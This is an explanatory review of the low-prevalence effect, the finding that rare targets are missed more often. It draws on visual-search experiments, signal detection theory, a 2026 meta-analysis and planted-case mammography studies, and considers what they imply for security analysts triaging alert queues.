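# The low-prevalence effect in security alert review: why rare attacks are missed and whether seeding known attacks helps

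## Alert queues and the discovery that rare targets are missed

The low-prevalence effect is a finding from the psychology of visual search that people miss a larger share of targets when targets become rare. Prevalence is the share of items that contain a target, so if ten of a thousand X-ray images show a weapon, the prevalence is 1%. The effect is a worry mainly in airport baggage screening and radiology, where trained people look through many images, almost all of them harmless. Security analysts do roughly similar work. They review queues of computer-generated alerts, most of them about harmless activity, and try to find the few caused by an attacker. It is not obvious that the effect carries over to analysts, because they read logs and ask colleagues questions, while baggage screeners decide by looking at a picture.

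### What an analyst does with an alert

A security alert is a record that a detection tool produces when something on a computer or network matches a pattern associated with attacks. The tool may be antivirus software, a firewall or an intrusion detection system, which compares network traffic with signatures (written descriptions of known malicious activity). Many organisations have a team, called the security operations centre (SOC), that monitors and investigates these alerts. Others pay an outside firm to do it.

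Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres (SOCs) and interviewed 21, at seven SOCs, five of them in the UK. Only two of the survey respondents used tools based on machine learning, so the study describes queues with little or no AI triage and is now dated. In AI triage, an automated system judges alerts first, closes some and passes the rest to people, which changes the share of attacks that people see.

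At most of these SOCs, alerts and raw logs flowed into a central platform called a SIEM (security information and event management). The SIEM puts them into a common format and applies correlation rules, many of which the analysts write themselves. A rule might require both an intrusion alert and an odd login on the same machine. When a rule matches, the SIEM raises a combined alert with a priority, and a person has to look at it.

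The next step is mostly investigation. The person checks whether the activity is still going on, which processes were running on the server, and whether the attack could even work on this machine, for example when the signature is for Linux and the machine runs Windows. Much of the relevant knowledge is local and isn't recorded in any database. One interviewee described time spent on heavy traffic from a customer to another company before it emerged that the customer had recently bought that company. Another's team puzzled over a flood of unusual network traffic that came from a new security tool nobody had told them about.

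The analyst then closes the alert as harmless, keeps investigating, or escalates it to someone more senior or to an incident responder. At an outside firm, escalating usually means notifying the customer, who decides what to do. Some SOCs assess their staff by the number of tickets they close, which rewards quickly closing alerts as harmless. But an engineer at one outside firm told Alahmadi and colleagues that most analysts were afraid not to raise an alert with the customer, and so raised a great many.

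An attack can succeed even after an organisation's technology has detected it. In 2013 attackers broke into the network of the American retailer Target and installed malware to steal customers' card details. A $1.6 million detection tool that Target had bought some months earlier raised an alert. The security operations centre in Bangalore escalated it to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. This case alone cannot establish whether the rarity of real attacks contributed to the failure.

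### Why most alerts are benign

Real attacks are rare in alert queues partly because they are rare among the events being checked. Suppose a tool checks a million events a day, ten of which belong to an attack. If it flags all ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless events, the queue will hold about 1,000 harmless alerts and ten real ones. That is a prevalence of about 1%, even though the tool classifies 99.9% of events correctly.

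Real tools are cruder than that. The people who write signatures often make them loose on purpose to catch every variant of a piece of malware, but loose signatures also match a lot of ordinary business activity. Alahmadi and colleagues heard about a customer that sells drop tables, a kind of folding table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to destroy data, so every sale set off an alert for a database attack. The SOC could not switch the signature off because the attack is sometimes real.

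One lead analyst in the study said that 99% of alerts were false positives, but interviewees used the term for two kinds of alert. Some alerts had no security-related event behind them, and interviewees called these false alarms. Many more were what one incident responder called "benign triggers", where the signature matched what it was written to detect but the activity was legitimate. In a typical case, the tool correctly identifies an outdated version of Java as vulnerable, but the organisation knows about it and keeps it for business reasons, so the alerts continue. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that the 99% consisted mostly of benign triggers and is therefore a poor measure of how well the technology works.

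The difference matters a lot to a tool's vendor, because a better signature can remove the first kind of alert, while only knowledge of the particular organisation can remove the second. It matters less for the psychology of the reviewer, who in both cases opens an alert and finds nothing to act on. Both kinds can be called "benign alerts", which leaves "false alarm" for its meaning in psychology, a mistake made by the reviewer.

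It is hard to tell how rare real attacks were in these queues. The 99% figure was one person's estimate of the alerts at one SOC. Ten of the survey respondents gave figures of their own, and the paper reports two of these. One respondent said that 1 in every 100 alerts investigated was an actual threat, and another said that 50 in every 200 were legitimate. These are self-reports, and the two people may not have been counting the same thing. Still, the range from 1% to 25% is wide enough that it is probably a mistake to speak of a single prevalence of attacks in alert queues.

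### Hits, misses and false alarms

In this example, which uses invented counts, an analyst must eventually escalate or close each of the 1,000 alerts in a queue. Ten of the alerts are real attacks.

| | Analyst escalates | Analyst closes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 7 (hits) | 3 (misses) | 10 |
| Benign alert | 20 (false alarms) | 970 (correct rejections) | 990 |

A hit is a real target that the reviewer finds, and a miss is one the reviewer overlooks. The hit rate and miss rate are shares of the real targets only, here 70% and 30%, and they always add up to 100%. A false alarm is a harmless item that the reviewer calls a threat. The false alarm rate is a share of the harmless items, here 20 out of 990, or about 2%.

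Overall accuracy is a nearly useless measure of detection in a queue like this. The analyst in the table made the right call on 977 of the 1,000 alerts (97.7%), but a colleague who closed every alert unread would score 99% and catch no attacks. A useful measure has to look only at the row of real attacks. In a real queue, those attacks are few, and their total is unknown because nobody has a list of the ones that everyone missed.

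### The 2005 experiment

In a laboratory, the experimenter does have such a list. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) gave 12 observers an artificial baggage-screening task, in which they looked for tools among other objects on a noisy background. A tool was present in half of the 200 trials in one condition and in 10% of 200 trials in another. In the third condition only 1% of trials contained a tool, so the experimenters ran 2,000 trials to show each observer 20 targets.

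Observers missed 7% of the tools at 50% prevalence, 16% at 10% prevalence and 30% at 1%. Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown (2013) summarize these results in the introduction to their own luggage-screening study, *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning*, and note that nearly all the errors were misses. False alarms were negligible, though they did occur in later experiments with more complex screening tasks. As prevalence fell, observers also became much quicker to report correctly that a picture held no tool.

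When targets are rare, people miss a larger share of them, even though there are fewer to miss. At 50% prevalence, each observer faced 100 tools and missed about seven, a miss rate of 7%. At 1% prevalence, each faced only 20 tools but still missed about six, a miss rate of about 30%. At the earlier 7% rate, they would have missed one or two of those 20.

The comparison between the two lower-prevalence conditions is even cleaner, because each observer faced 20 tools in each. They missed about three at 10% prevalence and about six at 1%. The conditions differed in the number of empty pictures between the tools.

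Tiredness or boredom could also explain why people missed a larger share of targets over 2,000 trials than over 200. A second experiment by Wolfe and colleagues partly addresses this by mixing targets of different rarity together. Observers missed 11% of the most common targets, 25% of the less common and 52% of the rarest. Fatigue should have hurt the search for all of these about equally, so the size of the gap suggests that rarity itself increases misses.

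Psychologists distinguish the low-prevalence effect from the vigilance decrement, which is a decline in detection over time on a monitoring task, regardless of how common targets are. Alert overload differs from both because it depends on the number of alerts. A team with twenty alerts a day and one real attack a year has very low prevalence but no overload.

The definition has expanded slightly since 2005. Cox (2026), in the conference abstract *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, describes low prevalence as typically reducing both hits and false alarms, which suggests that people demand more evidence before reporting a target and stop searching sooner when they see none. If that is right, a drop in false alarms in an alert queue could mean that reviewers have become better at telling attacks from harmless activity, or only that they have become more reluctant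 to call anything an attack.

### Targets rarer than one in a hundred

Target prevalence much below 1% is difficult to study in a laboratory. At a prevalence of 0.1%, an observer would need 20,000 trials to see 20 targets, and few volunteers will complete that many. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, avoided this problem by using data from *Airport Scanner*, a mobile phone game in which players act as security screeners.

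The 2026 paper *Repeated exposure to task-relevant and task-irrelevant information* uses data from the same game and explains how it works. Bags move along a conveyor belt through a simulated X-ray machine, and players tap any prohibited item they see. If they think a bag is clean, they can swipe it along faster for bonus points. They get feedback after each bag. The prohibited items range from scissors and water bottles to guns and dynamite, and some appear far more often than others.

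*Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, reports results from about 200 million trials. Of the 78 prohibited items, 30 were "ultra-rare", each appearing less than 0.15% of the time. Players missed these 73% of the time, compared with 8% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

The items in between matter too, because they show whether detection falls off a cliff at some point or slides. Mitroff and Biggs found that it slides, along a logarithmic curve:

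hit rate ≈ *a* + *b* × log(frequency)

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. On a curve of this form each tenfold drop in frequency costs about the same number of percentage points, so going from 1% to 0.1% does as much damage as going from 10% to 1%. The curve cannot hold for ever, as a hit rate has to stay between 0 and 100%. Within the range of the game it fitted very well, with an adjusted R² of .92. That means, roughly, that if one knows how often an item appears, one can account for about nine-tenths of the variation in how often players find it.

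The 27% figure calls for some caution because the players were members of the public playing for fun, and the game rewards speed. Players who have seen an item only a few times have also had little practice recognising it, so the figure probably reflects both low expectation and unfamiliarity, which the game's data as summarised here do not separate. A few badly drawn objects are unlikely to explain the result, since the relation is so regular across 78 objects. The direction also agrees with the laboratory work, where observers missed about half of the rarest targets when these were mixed with more common ones.

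The game extends the 2005 result by showing that the frequency of each particular item also mattered. Players who often found prohibited items could still miss the kinds that almost never appeared. Mitroff and Biggs compare this to mammography, where about 0.5% of cases involve cancer but architectural distortion, one sign of it, appears in fewer than 0.05%. An alert queue can have the same structure. If 1% of alerts are real and most of those are the same crude password-guessing, an analyst might see a given method of stealing data once in tens of thousands of alerts. The rarity of that method, rather than the overall rate of real alerts, may determine whether they recognise it.

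## How rarity and feedback shift a reviewer's decisions

A reviewer who misses a larger share of attacks as they become rare may have grown worse at telling attacks from harmless activity, or may tell them apart as well as ever but want more evidence before calling anything an attack. Training in what attacks look like would do little in the second case, because the reviewer already recognises them. Signal detection theory, a standard model in psychology for yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence, uses separate measures for the ability to tell attacks from harmless activity and the readiness to call something an attack.

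### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose a reviewer's impressions of how suspicious alerts are fall along a line. The impressions of harmless alerts form a bell curve. Those of attacks form another bell curve, further towards the suspicious end, and the two overlap because some harmless alerts look more suspicious than some attacks. Sensitivity, d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the peaks in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the point beyond which the reviewer says "threat". It is measured from the midpoint between the peaks, so a positive c means that the reviewer leans towards "harmless".

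Nobody can observe these impressions directly, but the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F are enough to calculate both numbers:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) = 0, z(84%) = 1, z(16%) = −1 and z(2.3%) = −2.

A reviewer who finds 84% of attacks and wrongly flags 16% of harmless alerts has a sensitivity of d′ = 1 − (−1) = 2 and a criterion of c = 0. If the reviewer starts to demand more evidence and c rises from 0 to 1, hits fall from 84% to 50% and false alarms from 16% to about 2%. Sensitivity is still 2, so the reviewer can distinguish attacks from harmless alerts as well as before, but now misses half of the attacks.

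The analyst in the earlier example, who caught seven of ten attacks and wrongly escalated 20 of 990 benign alerts, has a d′ of about 2.6 and a c of about 0.8. A manager who looked only at the 30% miss rate would not know which of these numbers to change.

### When a high criterion is the right one

It may seem obvious that a reviewer should never let c drift upwards. In fact there is an ideal criterion for any given prevalence, and it rises as targets become rare. If *p* is the prevalence, the criterion that keeps the total cost of errors lowest is

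c = ln[((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / d′

An impression at position *x* on the line is e^(d′*x*) times as likely to come from an attack as from a harmless alert. Multiplying this by the prior odds of an attack, *p*/(1 − *p*), gives the odds that the alert is real. Saying "threat" is the better choice when those odds, times the loss from a miss, exceed the loss from a false alarm. Solving for *x* gives the formula.

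At a prevalence of 50% with equal costs, the logarithm is zero and so is the ideal c. At 1%, with equal costs and a d′ of 2, the ideal c is ln(99)/2, or about 2.3. A reviewer using that criterion would find only about 10% of the attacks. The table shows the results of several criteria for a queue of 1,000 alerts, ten of them attacks, with d′ fixed at 2.

| Criterion c | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Attacks missed, of 10 | Benign alerts escalated, of 990 |
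|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.16 | 98% | 56% | 0.2 | about 560 |
| 0 | 84% | 16% | 1.6 | about 160 |
| 1 | 50% | 2% | 5 | about 23 |
| 2.3 | 10% | 0.05% | 9 | fewer than 1 |

With c at 2.3, the reviewer makes about 9.5 errors per thousand alerts on average, compared with ten if they close every alert unread and about 160 if they use the neutral criterion of 0. So if misses and false alarms are equally bad, the reviewer does best by missing nine attacks out of ten, and a rise in misses at low prevalence can be a sensible response to the odds.

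Equal costs are unrealistic in security, where a false alarm may waste an hour and a miss may expose a company's customer data. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the ideal c at 1% prevalence returns to 0. If it costs 1,000 times as much, the ideal c is −1.16, and the reviewer should escalate more than half of the harmless alerts. A reviewer with such costs who drifts to a c of 1 or 2 does real damage by missing attacks. But the advice to escalate 560 harmless alerts also shows a weakness of the formula, which assigns the same cost to every false alarm. The 500th needless escalation probably costs more than the first, because by then nobody has time to investigate properly.

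A reviewer with higher sensitivity can adjust for the rarity of attacks and still find more of them. At 1% prevalence, with misses and false alarms weighted equally, a reviewer with a d′ of 3 has an ideal c of about 1.5 and finds roughly half of the attacks, compared with a tenth at a d′ of 2.

### Looking less and demanding more

Probably no one reviewing alerts or luggage works out logarithms. The criterion c also summarises a person's answers without identifying what led to them. A person may say "threat" less often because they inspect everything but want more proof, because they stop looking early, or because they press "clear" out of habit.

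Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, argued that rarity shifts two separate thresholds. The first is the criterion, the amount of evidence a searcher needs before identifying an item as a target. The second is the quitting threshold, which determines when a searcher stops looking and reports that no target is present. Earlier quitting fits the observation that people report "nothing here" much faster when targets are rare.

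Eye tracking can distinguish early quitting from strict identification because it records whether the searcher ever looked at the target. Peltier and Becker (2016) used it in a search task where targets appeared in 10% of displays. According to Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, observers had never looked at the target in 76% of misses, and had looked at it but failed to report it in the rest. When targets were rare, observers also spent less time on each harmless item and more on each target, which Peltier and Becker interpreted as a bias towards "harmless" at the start of every inspection.

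In an alert queue, an analyst who quits early would pull three logs instead of ten before closing the alert. One who is too strict about identifying attacks would find the odd login but decide that it was probably somebody on holiday. A mandatory list of checks might prevent the early closure, but it would not make the analyst more willing to treat the login as a sign of an attack.

The 76% figure comes from a task in which people search pictures for one small object among many, so it is unlikely to apply directly to alert review. Software has already picked out the suspicious event for the analyst, which removes part of the search. But the decisive evidence may be in a log that the alert doesn't reference, so the analyst can still easily stop searching too soon.

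Expectations about the next item appear to be enough to move both thresholds. In *Probability cueing influences miss rate and decision criterion in visual searches*, Ishibashi and Kita (2014) gave observers cues to how likely a target was. The cues affected miss rates, the average criterion and the time people took to report that no target was present. A "low severity" label might work the same way in alert review, although Ishibashi and Kita did not test this.

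People sometimes answer from expectation without having seen a target. In an experiment in *Prevalence-Based Decisions Undermine Visual Search* (2013), participants could click on the target or press a button to report that a target was present but they had not found it. They used the button more when the search was difficult and when targets were common. When targets are rare, the same habit would lead people to answer "absent" after an inconclusive search.

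Schwark, Sandry and colleagues (2012), in *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search*, proposed that the shift could occur because people try to make about as many misses as false alarms. This leads to a neutral criterion at 50% prevalence but not at 1%, because there are so few targets to miss. In the queue of 1,000 alerts, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 would balance the two kinds of error at about seven each, with a c of roughly 1.5. The false-alarm rate would be below 1%, but the reviewer would miss about 70% of the attacks.

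To test whether people try to balance their errors, Schwark and colleagues falsely told participants that some of their correct "absent" answers had been misses. Participants then found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms. This fits the idea of balancing errors, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the false messages made targets seem more common.

### Hasty answers that people can correct

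Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that many misses were premature key presses rather than failures to see the target. Someone who has pressed the "absent" key hundreds of times in a row may press it again an instant before realising that there is a target. If so, they should be able to correct the mistake.

Twenty young adults looked for a tool among up to 18 blurred, grey objects. A tool was present in 50% of trials in one block, 10% in another and 2% in a third. Only half of the participants had an extra key that let them reverse their previous answer.

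| Target prevalence | Misses without correction key | Misses with key, before corrections | Misses with key, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

Participants with the key initially missed about as many targets as those without it, so having it did not make them search more carefully. They then corrected most of their misses of the rarest targets. Participants without the key also seem to have noticed some of their errors. In the 2% block, they took about 160 milliseconds longer on the trial after a miss than on the trial before it, although nobody had told them they were wrong.

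This result is a reason to interpret c cautiously. For the people without the correction key, the group averages give a d′ of about 3.7 at every prevalence, while c rises from 0.6 at 50% to 1.0 at 10% and 1.4 at 2%. (These values are rough because each depends on only four to seven false alarms across ten people.) The correction key suggests that many of the misses came from people who had all the evidence they needed but answered too fast, even though the same values would fit observers with constant ability who demand more evidence as prevalence falls.

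Fleck and Mitroff's conclusion that prevalence does not affect errors in correctable searches seems too strong. Even after corrections, misses rose from 4% to 10%. The difference was not statistically significant, but with ten people in the group, it could still be real. Van Wert and colleagues replied in 2009 with three experiments on realistic X-ray images of luggage, and found that the low-prevalence effect persisted even when people could correct their answers. Presumably a correction key is of little use to someone who never found the knife in a cluttered bag.

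Researchers also disagree about how far haste explains the misses. Fleck and Mitroff found that observers answered about 230 milliseconds faster in the run-up to a miss than before a hit. But in earlier work by Wolfe's group, miss rates stayed fairly high even when observers got "speeding tickets" for answering too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff replied that observers may have avoided the tickets by waiting before they began to search, or that the delay was too short to stop the habitual response. The ticket result is therefore evidence, though not decisive, that haste doesn't fully explain the misses.

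Haste of this sort is probably a minor cause of missed attacks. Fleck and Mitroff's participants took less than three seconds per trial on average, and the two researchers doubted that their explanation applied to radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. An analyst who checks logs and asks a colleague about a server also has plenty of time to notice a slip. Haste seems more likely to matter when someone closes a page of familiar-looking alerts in bulk, and being able to reopen a ticket might well help in that case.

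### Displays that people monitor continuously

Quitting early can explain misses only when the reviewer decides when to end a search. A person who watches a radar screen or a live feed of alerts never declares it clear and moves on to the next one. If early quitting causes most misses, the low-prevalence effect should be much smaller in such a task.

Becker and colleagues tested this online. In one condition, participants watched 24 letter-like shapes drift across the screen for 24 minutes, with old shapes constantly leaving and new ones arriving. They pressed a key only when they saw a target, either a T or an L depending on the participant. In the comparison condition, the shapes stood still and a new display appeared every six seconds. The target was present in either 40% or 10% of the six-second periods, and nobody received feedback.

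The hit rate fell from 48% for the more common targets to 44% for the rarer ones, averaged over moving and still displays. The drop was not detectably smaller when the shapes moved. In a second experiment, everyone searched for both letters, one four times as common as the other. The hit rate was 41% for the common letter and 37% for the rare one, again with no detectable difference between moving and still displays.

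Becker and colleagues suggest that rarity raises an *activation threshold* for inspecting objects. They build on an older model of visual search, in which the visual system gives every object a rough rating based on how much it stands out and how closely it resembles the target. Only objects rated above the threshold receive attention. If the threshold rises, a person inspects fewer objects and misses more targets, whether or not the display ever ends. In a still picture, the person also finishes sooner, so on this view people quit early because they are choosier about what to inspect.

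The evidence for this is indirect. Becker and colleagues did not track eye movements, so they could not tell whether participants had failed to select the target, had looked at it without recognising it, or had stopped watching the screen. A stricter identification threshold could also explain the results. Both drops were about five percentage points, far smaller than the drop in the 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, but that experiment compared a much wider range of prevalence.

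Other work supports the more modest claim that the effect can occur without early quitting. In vigilance experiments from the 1960s, Colquhoun and Baddeley showed people a series of circle patterns that changed automatically, and people missed more of the slightly enlarged circles when these were rare. Chan and Chan (2022), in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, used objects that stayed in place and gradually changed, and people had no option to answer "absent". In one of their experiments, people missed more orientation-defined targets in sessions where colour-defined targets were more common. Muhl-Richardson and colleagues found no effect of prevalence on accuracy in a similar task, but they thought their targets might have been on screen too briefly in every condition to reveal one.

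The activation threshold suggests that an analyst who picks alerts from a scrolling feed can miss an attack by never opening its alert. A review of closed tickets would not uncover this kind of miss, because the analyst made no decision for a ticket to record.

### The 2026 meta-analysis

Most of these experiments are small, so it helps to look at their combined results. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison set a low-prevalence search, with targets in 1–30% of trials, against one with targets in 40–60%. For each, they calculated the differences in sensitivity and criterion as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the number of standard deviations separating the two conditions.

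The average effect on the criterion was *g* = −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46), which is very large by the standards of psychology. Caruso and colleagues subtracted the low-prevalence value from the higher-prevalence one, so a negative effect means that people were more conservative when targets were rare. Individual studies varied a lot, but the effect in a new study should usually fall between about −3.5 and −0.1, which is entirely on the conservative side.

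The average effect on sensitivity was 0.13, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.37, which includes zero. The studies therefore don't reliably show that rarity makes people worse at telling targets from harmless items. Sensitivity may still decline in particular tasks. People who stop searching early can't detect targets they never looked at, which could reduce d′ slightly.

Caruso and colleagues also examined which study features were associated with larger shifts, focusing on feedback about whether an answer was correct. Criterion effects were about 0.97 more conservative in studies that gave feedback after every trial than in studies that gave none. This estimate is rather imprecise, with a confidence interval from −1.86 to −0.08. It was also one of only two significant results among 24 regressions, though this is less troubling because feedback was the hypothesis they set out to test.

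Even if the difference is taken at face value, the low-prevalence effect should still produce a sizeable shift without feedback. If the overall average is −1.80 and feedback accounts for a gap of 0.97, the average without feedback should lie between −0.8 and −1.8, depending on how many studies gave feedback. This bound is rough because the feedback analysis used 56 of the 62 effects.

In the other significant result, the criterion moved further when the gap in prevalence was larger, by about 0.05 for each extra percentage point. People seem to adjust to how rare targets are, with no sign of a special "rare target" mode that switches on below some level. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, or between shapes and objects from real screening tasks, although they had too little data on shapes to draw a conclusion about them.

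The average effect of −1.80 may be exaggerated. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the studies are a more likely explanation, and they point out that even a good number of unpublished null results would not overturn the finding. That is convincing about the effect's direction, but it doesn't rule out an exaggerated size. The team also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 effects that met their criteria, because the original publications had not reported enough data.

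For alert queues, the biggest gap in the evidence is at the lowest prevalence rates. Most of the low-prevalence conditions fell between 2% and 5%, and the selection rules excluded anything below 1%. The game data analysed by Mitroff and Biggs remain the main evidence about rarer targets, but they record how often players found each item, which does not establish whether the players' criterion kept shifting as targets became rarer.

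### When people widen the category instead

A well-known finding seems to contradict all this. In 2018, Levari and colleagues asked people to judge whether dots ranging from blue to purple were blue. At first, half of the dots came from the blue side, and that share gradually fell to 6%. As blue dots became rare, people began to call more of the ambiguous ones blue. They called this *prevalence-induced concept change*. Levari and colleagues also found it when people judged which faces were threatening and which scientific experiments were unethical, so it isn't limited to colour vision.

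In signal detection terms, the criterion (c) fell when it should have risen, so people needed less evidence to report a target. An analyst with this bias would start to see attacks in activity that would have seemed unremarkable in a month with more attacks.

In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) tested whether the contradiction arose because the dot experiments had given no feedback. They showed the same people 600 dots with feedback after every answer and 600 without. In both conditions, half of the first 200 dots came from the blue side, and then the share dropped without warning to 10%. After the drop, people became less willing to say "blue" when they got feedback, as in the low-prevalence effect, and more willing when they didn't. Sensitivity changed little in either condition.

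Lyu and colleagues attribute the reversal to what people can monitor. Without feedback, people can notice how often they give each answer. Someone who has not said "blue" for a while may suspect they have become too strict, and become less so. With feedback, people learn about their errors. Most items at low prevalence are harmless, so a larger share of the errors are false alarms, and people respond by becoming stricter. People may make both adjustments without conscious reasoning.

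In a second experiment, with shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, the result depended on the order of the conditions. People who started without feedback widened the category when the rounded shapes became rare, but people who had just finished the condition with feedback did not. They seemed to carry over what they had learned about rarity and keep their stricter criterion after the feedback stopped.

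Feedback also increased misses of the clearest targets, the dots at the blue end of the range. A shift in the boundary between blue and purple does not easily explain these misses. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people were also answering too quickly, since response times were shorter at low prevalence, so haste may have contributed, as it does in visual search.

Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on spotting road hazards and identifying cancerous blood cells in which low prevalence made people more conservative only when they received feedback. Without feedback, their criterion did not reliably become looser. In the blood-cell study, this held for both experts and novices. Lyu and colleagues report a similar pattern for a fingerprint-matching task. In practical tasks, then, withholding feedback seems more likely to weaken or remove the conservative bias than to reverse it.

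Fleck and Mitroff's participants received no feedback and still missed 31% of the rarest targets, three times the share they missed at 50% prevalence. But the experimenters had warned them that targets would generally be very rare, and before each set of 200 trials the participants saw on screen whether prevalence would be high, medium or low. Perhaps feedback matters mainly because people learn the prevalence from it, in which case those who learn it another way should show the effect too. Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff supported this in 2021 by finding that small changes in the initial instructions strongly affected searches without feedback.

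### Which bias to expect in an analyst

Security analysts seem at first to resemble the people who received no feedback. Closing an alert usually ends the case, so the analyst seldom learns whether it was an attack. Caruso and colleagues warn that experiments with constant feedback may overstate the low-prevalence effect for workplaces where feedback is scarce, and alert review seems to be one of them.

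But analysts don't need feedback on each alert to know that attacks are rare. Their colleagues tell them, and most of the alerts they investigate turn out to be benign. In this respect analysts are closer to Fleck and Mitroff's participants, who knew the prevalence in advance and missed many rare targets, than to the people in the dot experiment, who had no way of knowing that the mix had changed.

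The feedback analysts do receive is also lopsided. A senior colleague or a customer may tell them that an alert they escalated was nothing, but nobody replies when they close one. The reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a c of 1, who finds five attacks, misses five and raises 23 false alarms in a queue of 1,000 alerts, could hear about all 23 false alarms and none of the misses. If people try to balance the errors they know about, as Schwark and colleagues proposed, this should make them even more conservative. None of the experiments above gave feedback only on "threat" answers, so this is a prediction, but it seems at least as plausible as the idea that analysts behave like people with no feedback. Feedback on inserted attacks would be one way to make the misses visible.

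Other pressures push reviewers toward escalating more. "Suspicious" has no sharper boundary than "blue", and a team that has not seen a real attack for months may begin to escalate activity that it would once have ignored. An engineer in Alahmadi and colleagues' study described analysts who were afraid not to raise alerts with customers. Those analysts were certainly not conservative, but a widening category isn't needed to explain their behavior. If a customer will forgive a needless call but not a missed breach, the formula gives a low criterion.

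So the direction of the bias probably differs between teams. It is reasonable to expect a conservative shift where false alarms bring complaints or managers reward closed tickets, and a weaker or opposite shift where escalations get no response and a miss could end a contract. A change in the number of escalations would not show which shift had happened, because a team may also escalate fewer alerts when there are fewer attacks. To calculate c, a manager needs a hit rate, which requires attacks that somebody already knows are there.

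The timing of feedback may also matter. Analysts may learn of a miss weeks later, if they learn of it at all, after an intruder has turned up elsewhere on the network. Lyu and colleagues regard the effects of delayed or incomplete feedback on the criterion as unknown and call for experiments. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect of feedback that arrived only at the end of a block of trials, but all six of their estimates came from a single publication. They also cite evidence that delay disrupts the learning people do without noticing, but not deliberate learning. They suspect that the criterion drifts through the unnoticed kind. If so, news of a breach three weeks later may teach analysts a good deal about that attack but do little to change how readily they close the next alert.

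## Whether trained baggage screeners and radiologists show the effect at work

Most of the people in these experiments had nothing to lose by missing a target. Radiologists and airport screeners are trained to find rare targets, and someone may die if they miss one, so they might be careful enough to avoid the effect. To find out, researchers have to plant known targets in real work, or follow patients for years to see who falls ill.

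### Known cancers in routine mammography

Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 old mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) under fictitious names to the normal workload of a large academic hospital's breast-screening service. Fifty showed a cancer, and 50 came from women who had stayed healthy for at least two years. The additions raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. Each planted case was read by one of 14 specialists, who had 5 to 30 years of experience. All had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a case as planted.

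Nine months after this phase ended, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory in about three hours. Half of the cases now contained cancer, and the readers knew they were in a study.

The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%) in the clinic and an average of 12% in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so all 15 were visible. False alarms were slightly less common in the clinic (20% of healthy cases, compared with 27% in the laboratory), but the difference was not statistically significant.

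Some of the planted cancers came from mammograms that a radiologist had read as clear a year or two before the diagnosis. This probably made the set harder than usual, so the 30% is not an estimate of how many cancers the hospital normally misses.

Rarity may not have caused the whole difference, because the laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, since radiologists should try harder when they think a real patient is involved. That seems right, but a radiologist in a test may also have fewer interruptions and examine every case closely because finding cancers is the point of the exercise. A cleaner comparison was impractical, because radiologists in the clinic would have noticed at once if half of their patients had cancer, and a laboratory test at 1% prevalence would have required them to read thousands of healthy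 cases.

The error rates also suggest that more than the criterion changed. The clinic's figures give a d′ of about 1.4. If the radiologists had only relaxed their criterion until false alarms rose from 20% to 27%, misses should have fallen to about 23%, but they fell to 12%. Perhaps the radiologists searched more thoroughly in the laboratory. But the clinic's false alarm rate is based on only 50 readings, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. If it was near 11%, a criterion shift alone could explain the results.

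### Why laboratory studies of radiologists found less

In 2003, Gur and colleagues varied prevalence in a laboratory and found no change in how well readers separated abnormal cases from normal ones. Evans and colleagues argue that this result is compatible with theirs because of how Gur's team measured performance.

The measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Readers rate how confident they are that each case is abnormal, and researchers plot the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible cut-off on the scale. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal case gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen normal one. If a reader becomes less willing to call cases abnormal and lowers every rating by the same amount, the order of the cases stays the same and so does the area. At work, though, a radiologist has to decide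 whether to recall each patient for more tests, and one who has become less willing to call cases abnormal will recall fewer of the women who have cancer.

Gur and colleagues reanalysed their data in 2008 and found that confidence ratings changed with prevalence in a way that fits a criterion shift. Their earlier result is therefore good evidence against a large loss of sensitivity, but only weak evidence that low prevalence doesn't cause extra misses.

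Readers in a laboratory also know that someone is testing them, and they may expect to find disease whatever the experimenter says about prevalence. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* describes two studies by Reed and colleagues that changed only what readers expected. In each study, 22 experienced radiologists assessed 30 chest X-rays, 15 of them abnormal. The researchers told them in different sessions that 9, 15 or 22 were abnormal. Radiologists spent 8–10 seconds on a normal image when they expected the fewest abnormalities and 17–18 seconds when they expected the most.

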